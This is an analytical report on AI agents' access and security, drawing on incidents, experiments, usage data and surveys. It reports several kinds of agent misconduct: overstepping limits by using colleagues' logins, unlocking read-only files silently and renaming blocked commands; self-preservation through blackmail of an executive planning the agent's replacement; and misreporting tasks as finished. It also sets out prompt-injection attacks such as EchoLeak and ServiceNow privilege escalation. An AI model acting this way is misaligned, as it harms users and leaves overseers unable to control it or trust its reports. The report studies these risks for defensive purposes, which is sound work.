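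Segal also pointed out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He had no information about whether this happened at Binance. Such silence lengthens the delay before correction, which is Christiano's k. Binance had nine days between the misuse of its AI tool and the theft. Segal suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

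Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system. It has also replaced the compromised computers and cancelled the engineers' old credentials.

### Messages that borrow an assistant's access

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. It can normally read whatever the employee asking can read. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let outsiders use this access through prompt injection.

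An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions written for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information out of the company. The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft had a filter for such instructions, but researchers found a way past it.

Aim Security had reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft took about five months to fix it. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done with an assistant's access, not of harm to any company.

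ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT and support requests. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that an employee with few permissions could exploit a flaw in its AI agents. The employee could write instructions in an ordinary support record and wait for a more senior colleague's agent to read it. That agent could then have a more powerful agent change records or even make the employee an administrator. The agents acted with the permissions of the colleague who had started the task.

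A researcher demonstrated this technique, and AppOmni did not report any real attacks that used it. ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. That left customers to reduce the risk themselves, for example by requiring a person to approve powerful agents' actions or keeping those agents on separate teams from the agents that read support records.

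In January 2026, AppOmni disclosed another, more conventional flaw in ServiceNow's software. An outsider who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and instruct AI agents to take actions such as creating a new administrator account. ServiceNow had fixed the flaw for most customers in October 2025 and knew of no attacks. The weakness was in how the software checked identities and could exist without AI, but the agents made it worse by giving an impostor a quick way to gain lasting control.

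### The attacker's privileges and the agent's permissions

Security engineers call it privilege escalation when attackers gain permissions they are not supposed to have. Permission creep adds entries to an agent's row in the access matrix. An attacker who escalates through an agent instead uses the entries already there, and so can gain a great deal even if the agent's permissions have not changed since it was approved.

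An attacker who takes over an agent gains access to whatever the agent can reach and the attacker cannot. Suppose the documentation assistant has its own account, which can open 1,000 confidential files, and an employee can already open 700 of them. The table shows how many more files each attacker could open by taking over the assistant, before and after an administrator gives the assistant access to another 500 that the employee cannot open.

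| Attacker | Files already open to the attacker | Gain at approval | Gain after permission creep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Employee | 700 | 300 | 800 |

Permission creep increases what an attacker can gain, but even without it the outsider gains 1,000 files.

The calculation also shows the limits of a common remedy for the confused deputy problem, which is to make an agent act with its user's permissions. Employees then gain nothing by tricking their own assistants, but EchoLeak would have let an outsider use the victim's permissions, and Costello's attack would have let a junior employee use a senior colleague's. The remedy fails if the agent follows instructions from anyone other than its user, and that can't be ruled out for an agent that reads other people's messages.

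Like the accidents without an attacker, these cases are weak evidence of drift. Salesloft's customers may have widened the Drift chatbot's access over the years, and Binance may have done the same with its AI tool, but the public accounts contain no evidence of either.

### Whether these are ordinary security failures

A sceptic could call the two real thefts ordinary security failures that happened to involve AI products, and would be right about Drift. Salesloft told its customers that the attackers got into its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the theft did not result from a weakness in Drift.

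The company had an interest in defending its product and had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account, but nothing in the public record suggests that the attackers had to deceive Drift's chatbot or even use it. A simple program for booking meetings would have been just as useful to them if it had held the same tokens. News outlets stressed the AI more than the investigators did. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* calls Drift a "third-party AI agent", while Larsen and colleagues call it a "third-party application" and never mention AI.

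AI may still have contributed indirectly, since a chatbot is more useful when it can look up a customer's history, which gives companies a reason to connect it to their records. But companies connected sales software to Salesforce long before they had chatbots.

The reply is harder to assess for Binance. Attackers who control one computer in a company commonly use the company's own software to reach others, and a conventional tool for managing employees' computers might have served these attackers equally well. They had already broken into one wallet engineer's computer in June without the AI tool, and would quite possibly have found another route if it had not existed. But if the tool was an agent that could run commands for any engineer who asked, it may have saved them much of the work of finding a route. Binance would have to publish more about what the tool did on 20 October to settle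 this.

Segal called the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The earlier Drift incident could also qualify, but unlike Binance's attackers, who used the AI tool itself, the Drift attackers used the tokens and didn't need the tool.

The reply fails for EchoLeak. An ordinary search program would only display a malicious email, and the attack would go no further unless the employee was fooled. Copilot could follow the email's instructions without the employee being fooled, because language models cannot reliably separate text to be read from instructions to be followed. Microsoft closed one route for getting data out, but this weakness remains, so an agent that reads outside messages needs limits on what it can reach and where it can send information.

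The largest known losses therefore came from attacks in which AI played a small or uncertain part, and the flaws that depended most on AI have no known victims. Attackers may find stolen tokens easier and more reliable than prompt injection. Researchers may also have found the worst flaws before attackers did. Some attacks may also go unnoticed, since the victim of one like EchoLeak might see only a normal answer to a normal question.

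## What controlled experiments show

Incident reports leave out the agents that never misuse their spare access, but researchers can count those agents in experiments. Ideally, they give an agent the same task many times and change only its access, so that any change in its behaviour must come from the access. Several studies from 2026 come close to this, mostly in simulated workplaces.

### More tools than the request needs

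A banking agent needs only one tool to answer "check my balance", but it may also look up past transactions and card details. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) counted such unnecessary calls in 720 requests across eight fields, including banking and healthcare. All seven models tested made some, with an average of about 0.7 per request.

The researchers then kept the requests the same and varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48. Agents with more tools made more unnecessary calls, but the increase levelled off at about 24 tools, when agents were calling roughly twice as many tools as they needed. Many of the added tools were probably unrelated to the request, since each field had only six. This suggests that if an agent's permissions grow from 10 to 47, as in the earlier illustration, the number it uses on an ordinary day will grow by a smaller proportion, though the worst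 it could do still depends on all 47.

Agents almost stopped making unnecessary tool calls when the researchers gave them a list of exactly the tools each request required. As the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, unnecessary calls increased roughly in proportion to the number added. An approximate list therefore protects much less, and a company seldom knows the exact list in advance.

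Agents also did almost exactly what was necessary when a request was precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed when it was vague. The researchers used a strict standard, counting any call the request did not literally require as unnecessary. Even so, human raters considered 71% of a sample of 340 such calls unwanted and 12% welcome.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent had six tools that could each complete the task, but three had more privileges than necessary. Six of the eleven models used one of those three in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 65%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

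The weaker tools in these tests returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. In 13 others it switched to one after trying a single weaker tool, and in another 35 it switched after trying two. An agent that seems careful while everything works may therefore use more of its access during an outage, when its supervisors are also likely to be busy.

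Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools. It made one small Qwen model much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed directly at privileges worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B from 65% to 27%. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) also used targeted training to cut a small model's errors of excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. Developers can therefore change this habit, at least in small models.

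In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) report one of the most dramatic results, but it is also one of the weakest. They told two models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time. The models broke the rules in up to 85% of runs when they had a payment tool, and in none when they didn't. But a model with no payment tool cannot make a forbidden payment, so it was bound to look safer in this comparison. Both models were also old and much weaker than current ones. The experiment does include a good example of a workaround, in which an agent split a $2,000 transfer into two payments of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited.

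### Whether agents use the keys they find

The documentation assistant could damage the production database only if it found the key and then used it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) collected data on both steps for *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They gave small open models restricted accounts on a fictional shop's databases and left an administrator's credential in one of the tables.

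The agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), a low figure mostly because they rarely came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, usually to make a change that their own account did not allow. In a task designed to tempt agents into using the credential, none of them found it. They did try to guess an administrator's login in 127 of 288 trials, but the databases refused every guess.

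The researchers decided only after seeing their data to count uses of the credential, and larger models might behave differently. Still, the experiment shows why a company should take little reassurance from an agent that has never used a stray key, since the agent may not yet have opened a file that contains one.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three larger models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway through, and had another model play the user and supply the results of the agent's commands from that point. In one scenario, the agent's login stopped working while a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. In some of the other sessions, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the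 login, so the rate among agents that saw it must have been higher.

One DeepSeek agent reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky" and then switched to a colleague's account anyway. The user objected and asked whether the agent could close the request it had made in the colleague's name. The agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

The same models got around the obstacle far more often when it was a read-only file, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, identified the setting that prevented changes to a file, removed it, and continued without telling the user that it had left the file unlocked. A read-only file is easier to mistake for a configuration error than a login in someone else's name, so the agents may not have treated it as a deliberate restriction.

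### How much narrower permissions help

Kaya and colleagues also compared agents on the same tasks using either a database's default account, which is often an administrator's, or a restricted account based on the supplier's advice. Restricted accounts reduced permanent losses on six of eight databases, but the improvement was clear on only two.

Restricted accounts mainly stopped agents from deleting a backup copy stored beside the shop's original records. On four of the databases, they hardly changed how often agents destroyed the originals. The agents still had permission to delete individual records, and a third to just over half of these losses happened because an agent followed a deletion instruction that the researchers had hidden in the data. Least privilege cannot prevent harm from a permission that the job requires, as with the clerk who sold driving licences.

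Being able to undo mistakes made a large difference. With default access, agents caused permanent losses in up to 15% of trials on some databases but in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which automatically saves a copy before it deletes a table. The test set-up probably exaggerated the losses on MySQL, because the researchers had removed the log that might have restored the data. Still, the result supports Railway's decision after the PocketOS incident to delay deletions.

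### Written rules and the product around the model

The simplest way to keep an agent from using spare access is to tell it not to. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it.

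In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the rule that told an agent what it was allowed to touch. Their scenarios included requests to tidy a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. In 76 pairs of scenarios, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of cases with this rule in the prompt and in 15.8% without it. With a different model, the difference was 17 percentage points in these pairs but under 3 in a larger and more varied set, so the effect may be smaller in general.

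The product around the model made a bigger difference. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% when it ran in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing. A reviewer therefore can't judge an agent by its model alone. The researchers had switched off permission checks, so these figures don't show how Claude Code performs with them on.

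Rules can also have side effects. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave several coding agents a one-page file of rules. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed a general rule in the file even where it conflicted with the task, and its score on the task fell from 99% to 68%. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found an access token and used it in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it, but that is too few runs to prove that the file protected the token. Attempts to cross any of the boundaries Dhuri set were rare, at 5 in 90 steps, and a filter outside the agent's control blocked them all.

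A written rule makes it less likely that an agent will use a key, but does not change what the key opens.

### The blackmail experiment and newer models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 is the best-known experiment on agents inside companies. It gave 16 models from several developers the routine job of handling email at a fictional company and let them send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

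Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether its goals conflicted with the company's. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour, which almost disappeared when the researchers removed both. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

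The researchers stressed that their scenarios deliberately left the agent few options and put the affair and the planned replacement conspicuously close together. They knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (7%), so both numbers are hard to apply to a real workplace.

The study varied the agent's motives rather than its access. An agent that handles email has to read it, so narrower permissions would not have hidden the affair. The study therefore shows that a routine job can expose an agent to dangerous information, but it provides little evidence about how agents use access they don't need.

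*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) separated motive from access more cleanly. Two copies of a model each had to prepare a software release before a deadline. Each had permission to cancel the other's work, but its instructions assigned it only its own release. Kanchi kept these permissions fixed and varied three things: whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether the prompt listed cancelling the other's work as an option, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. The table shows in how many of 52 runs an agent interfered with the other's release.

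| Reward | How the prompt presented interference | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

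This is some of the best evidence for the sceptic, because agents left their spare access alone unless something drew attention to it and gave them a reason to use it. But it also shows a problem with assigning tiers by job or by permissions. Both are the same in every row, so a reviewer who checked only those would put an agent that never interferes in the same tier as one that always does. A team could move an agent from the top row to the bottom by changing its targets and its menu of actions, without needing an administrator to approve a new permission.

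The newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with no interference in 100 runs, although many of these runs used easier versions of the test. Each model had only 10 runs in the version that most tempted earlier models. When they explained themselves, they usually objected that interference would be harmful or unfair, and much less often that the work belonged to another agent, so they might be less careful with access that seems harmless to misuse. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested.

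Developers still report overeager behaviour in recent models. Lim and Neo cite several examples from 2026, including some from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a command by giving the command another name, one of what Anthropic calls "rare instances". OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive, which fits the model's results in Lim and Neo's tests. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in its account of Claude Code's safety controls that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. For a company supervising an ordinary internal agent, overeager help is therefore a more pressing concern than an agent pursuing its own goals.

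### Ordinary pressure and hidden instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether agents stay within their instructions. The team built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In one task, a user asks an agent to work out why some code fails and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but has no permission to post, much like the agent in the Meta incident. Four models, each tested in three agent products and at two levels of reasoning effort, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

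More reasoning made no overall difference to how often the agents overstepped. They overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference small enough to be chance. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent will become more cautious when it reaches something important.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. Asking may have helped, since the simulated user refused any proposal that went too far. But agents may also have asked more often on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway.

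In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). But in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written malicious instructions succeeded about 91% of the time against agents that decided on each step as they went, and 79% against agents that made a plan first. The success rate evidently depends on how good the attack is, and a real attacker can keep trying until one works, so the first result does not show that attackers are the smaller danger.

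### Two weeks is a long experiment

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. The 286 tasks had a five-minute limit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks do not represent long assignments. Yang and colleagues stopped after five turns, and Lim and Neo allowed at most three exchanges after the cut. None of these researchers added permissions to an agent month by month or tracked whether its supervisors lost interest.

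In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files, a shell for running commands, and memory that lasted between conversations. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users and others tried to cause trouble. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and took destructive actions on their own systems. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Such reports would mislead a supervisor who relied on them.

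The study consists of eleven cases chosen to illustrate failures, so it can't show how often agents fail. In some cases, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, which is a possible route to drift that short tests would miss. If agents remember bad shortcuts or pass them on, their behaviour can get worse while their permissions and models stay the same. But people were deliberately provoking the agents, and two weeks is short compared with the years over which bank employees accumulated permissions.

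Researchers have begun to work out how to measure permission creep in agents. *CreepScope* (2026) proposes separate measures for permissions that an agent no longer needs and permissions that it never needed. An expiry date removes the first kind, while the second calls for a better initial set-up.

Replacing an agent's model is one form of drift, and it is easy to test in a short experiment because the swap takes seconds. The results are mixed, so a company can't assume that an upgrade makes an agent more careful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left another agent's work alone where Sonnet 4.5 had not, but in *OverAct*, DeepSeek's newer model called 2.4 times as many tools as necessary, compared with 1.2 times for its older one. The older model also missed more of the tools it needed, so part of its apparent restraint came from doing less.

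### From a laboratory rate to a workplace

The 19.2% figure would overstate how often agents overstep in ordinary office work, because the researchers built their tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong. Most office tasks offer no such temptation. If one in 1,000 did, and agents overstepped in 19.2% of those, they would overstep in about one task in 5,200 overall. A company whose agents complete 500 tasks a day would then have a case roughly every ten days, and most cases would probably do little damage.

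Reassuring results need the same caution. If an agent misbehaves in none of 100 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3%. With only 10 runs, the number each newer Claude model had in the hardest version of Kanchi's test, it could be as high as about 26%. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Lim and Neo found that agents voiced this suspicion in only 5 of 900 sessions, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

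Real workplaces also have safeguards that researchers often remove to see what an agent would do by itself. Dhuri, for example, turned off every permission prompt. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent causes harm at a company that keeps the prompts on, but a better guide if the company's staff approve nearly every prompt.

Differences between conditions in an experiment probably carry over to a workplace better than the rates themselves. If a clear rule or a failed tool changes an agent's behaviour in a simulated company, it is reasonable to expect a change in the same direction in a real one, though not necessarily of the same size. To forecast from any of these results, a company would also need to know how often its own agents come across a spare key, a vague request or a broken tool.

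## What usage records and surveys show

Experiments can show how an agent behaves when it finds a credential it wasn't given, but not how often this happens at work. Usage records and surveys of companies come closer to showing that. The records are harder to dispute than the surveys, but they mostly cover the actions agents took, and an agent's stakes depend on everything its access allows it to do.

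### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sets of data. One was a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by customers' agents. The other came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

The longest stretches of independent work in Claude Code grew quickly. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted that long, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

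A long turn gives an agent more time to act before anyone has to check its work, though it is not dangerous in itself. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 150 actions in 25 minutes and 270 in 45. Christiano's k, the number of decisions before a correction arrives, could grow in the same proportion.

Experienced users let the agent run without approvals about twice as often as new users but also interrupted it more often, in 9 of every 100 turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

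The reasons for interrupting suggest that both interpretations are partly right. The most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users were therefore paying attention to the work. But none of the five common reasons that Anthropic lists is specifically to stop a dangerous action or an unauthorised use of access, although some corrections may have stopped one. A user who notices that an agent is fixing the wrong bug may still miss which access token it is using.

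The difference between new and experienced users may also exaggerate how much individuals change. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been relaxed about approvals from their first week. Claude Code also asked for approval at every step by default, and some new users may not have changed that setting yet.

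Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, so the decline does not necessarily mean that staff were neglecting oversight.

The customers' agents are more concerning. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. People therefore seem to supervise agents less on the tasks where the agents' steps are hardest to predict. But simple tasks can also be high-stakes, since one short command can delete a database.

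### Permission prompts and the new default

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users were accepting 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. The high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object when there is something substantial to read.

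A controlled study gives better evidence of inattention. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier research on complacency. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer whose own database was at risk would probably do better. But an engineer at work may see far more than 50 prompts. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

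Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Approval for these users is therefore now automatic by default, subject to the second model's check. Enterprise customers and those using the models through an API had to opt in at first. In late October, Anthropic was still telling Enterprise administrators to expect an email before the change reached them.

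The vendor therefore changed the kind of supervision, on a date it chose, for any team where neither the administrator nor the members had set a default. Suppose a reviewer approved a coding agent in the spring because "an engineer approves every command". By September that could have been false, even though nobody at the company had changed the agent's permissions or become careless. Based on the tester study, the new arrangement would be safer, but it would not be the one the reviewer approved.

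Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, a model did the grading, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Still, the figures show that serious unrequested harm happens in ordinary use, including when a person approves the steps.

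Human monitoring is a weak safeguard when agents run overnight. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it run until 5 a.m. By contrast, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common either practice is.

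AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* reports that tens of millions of internal coding sessions at OpenAI over about five months produced around 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. It reports no alerts at the highest severity.

### Eight irreversible actions a day

At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions that Anthropic found, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take

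1,000 × 0.008 = 8

irreversible actions a day, or 2,920 a year.

The 0.8% figure counts an email to a customer and the destruction of the customer's records equally, so it doesn't measure harm. If one irreversible action in 100,000 were disastrous, the agent would have about a 3% chance of causing a disaster in a year, but if one in 1,000 were, it would cause about three disasters a year. The 0.8% figure would be the same in both cases, and nobody has measured what share of irreversible actions are disastrous.

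Reversible actions can also cause disruption. Amazon could rebuild the environment that Kiro deleted, but the interruption lasted 13 hours. Even the people involved can find it hard to tell whether an action is reversible. PocketOS believed for three days that much of its data was gone, until Railway recovered it.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular agent. Nearly half the tool calls in the sample came from software engineering, and an agent that makes hundreds of small edits has more weight in the average than one that finishes its job in three steps. An agent that emails customers all day might take hundreds of irreversible actions, while a documentation assistant that only reads and answers would take almost none.

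The study's risk scores also may not account for an agent's access. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for how much harm it could do if something went wrong. Routine system health checks averaged 1.1. One agent could run such a check with a key that only reads the system's status, and another with a key that could shut the system down. If the score reflects only the check, both agents look equally safe. Usage records can therefore show that most agent actions are low-risk without showing that most agents are low-stakes.

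### Permissions that nobody uses

Access records come closer to showing what an agent could do. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, using data from Cyera and from Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions. Over 90 days, workers used only 4% of their permissions. Both companies put the unused 96% in their headlines.

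These workers are people, not agents, but an agent that runs under an employee's account also gets the permissions that the employee never uses.

Most of the 96% of permissions that go unused probably belong to people who don't use the software at all. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Those who did used 17% of their permissions. For an agent that takes over part of an active employee's work, 83% is the better estimate of unused access. That is still a lot, although some of it may be for tasks that come up once a year.

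Counting permissions can also understate access. In Oso's definition, someone who may read every document but reads only one has fully used that permission. The researchers also measured records separately and found that workers touched 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. An agent that inherited such a worker's account could use every permission and still have access to about eleven times as many sensitive records as the worker used.

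Oso also reports that 13% of workers could reach regulated data, such as health and financial records, and that 31% could change or delete sensitive data. Cyera describes both figures as if they referred to the same data, which would mean that more workers can change the data than can reach it. The 31% figure presumably covers a wider category of data.

Both companies predict that agents will use the access that people leave unused. In Oso's comparison, a team of people opens 9% of the records in 90 days and an agent opens all of them in seconds, but a note describes this as illustrative and "not a direct finding". The earlier experiment with spare tools suggests a smaller effect, since agents' unnecessary calls levelled off as the number of tools grew.

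Oso acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already pay for access management tools. Other companies might have more unused permissions, or they might be smaller and simpler.

Records of agents' own permissions are rarer. AlgeriaTech reports that the security company Opsin found "allow-all" permissions in 60% of agents set up with more than the default access. The 60% excludes agents left at the defaults. If a tenth of all agents had more than the default access, 6% of the total would have allow-all permissions. That could still be a serious problem, since the companies in Opsin's data averaged about one agent per employee, counting drafts.

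### Teleport's 76% and 17%

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required. The survey used telephone interviews, conducted in December 2025, with 205 security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. Teleport, which commissioned the interviews, sells software that controls access to companies' computer systems.

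The survey recorded access and incidents in the same interview and changed neither, so it can show only that they are correlated. If narrowing permissions could take the first group's incident rate from 76% to 17%, tiering agents by access would be easy to justify. Teleport promotes this causal interpretation. In *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, Pitts (2026) writes that least privilege "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x".

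Teleport doesn't publish the sizes of the two groups, but the other figures allow an estimate. Across all respondents, 59% reported a confirmed or suspected incident. If every organisation was in one of the two groups, and p is the share in the over-privileged group, then

0.76 × p + 0.17 × (1 − p) = 0.59,

which makes p about 0.71. The groups would then contain about 146 and 59 organisations. With 59 organisations, chance could easily move the 17% to anywhere between about 10% and 28%, but not close to 76%. If Teleport left some respondents out, the second group could be much smaller. Two incidents among 12 organisations would also give 17%.

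The estimate of 71% is close to the 70% of respondents who said, in another question, that their AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same work. Teleport may have used those answers to form the groups. If so, its "least privilege" group includes any organisation whose AI has as much access as an employee. That would be a generous definition of least privilege, because employees often have far more access than they use.

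An incident can also affect what people say about access. A security chief who has just dealt with a deleted database has probably reviewed the agent's permissions and found some it didn't need. Another, whose agent has the same permissions but has caused no trouble, may never have checked them and may describe them as appropriate. Their answers about access would then differ because of the incident, even though their agents have the same permissions.

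Counting suspected incidents adds to the problem. The 59% with incidents comprises 35% with a confirmed incident and 24% with only a suspected one. A respondent who worries about AI in general may be more likely both to suspect an incident and to consider the AI's access excessive. Teleport does not report confirmed incidents separately for each group.

Organisations that limit AI access may also test software more carefully, keep better backups or use less AI. Using less AI could matter a great deal. If every AI system had a 5% chance of an incident in a year, whatever its permissions, a company with 4 systems would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 28 would have a 76% chance. That is nearly as large as Teleport's gap, without any effect of access. But it requires a sevenfold difference in the number of systems, so the amount of AI used may not explain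 the whole gap.

Teleport explains some of its other results in a similar way. It attributes the high rate in financial services to those firms being further ahead in adopting AI, not to weaker security.

| Comparison | Higher incident rate | Lower incident rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's access | 76% (more than needed) | 17% (as needed) | 59 points |
| Industry | 84% (financial services) | 36% (lowest industry) | 48 points |
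| Confidence in AI deployment | 72% (confident) | 33% (neutral or not confident) | 39 points |
| Passwords and long-lived keys | 67% (high reliance) | 47% (low reliance) | 20 points |

Confident organisations probably use AI more, which could explain why they have more incidents in the third row. Organisations that give AI more access could also use it more. Teleport calls access the most predictive factor, but it compared the factors one at a time. To separate their effects, it would need to compare organisations in the same industry that use similar amounts of AI.

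It is also unclear how many of the incidents involved agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that the survey's definition of AI in infrastructure included chat tools and automated compliance work as well as agents, and that all the respondents were in the US.

Access still matters. An agent with no route to a database cannot delete it, and the incidents at PocketOS and Amazon both depended on excess permissions. But in the best available experiment, restricting database accounts clearly reduced permanent losses on only two of eight databases. A company that narrows its agents' access will probably see some benefit, but may not see a 4.5-fold drop in incidents.

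### What the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents said

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, has published three surveys on similar problems. In each case, a company that sells security products for AI agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted for Aembit, which manages agents' credentials. It found that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though only 21% agreed strongly and 53% agreed "somewhat". These figures reflect agreement with a general statement, not a count of permissions. Some respondents may have been thinking about the industry rather than their own employer, since 18% said their organisation used no agents.

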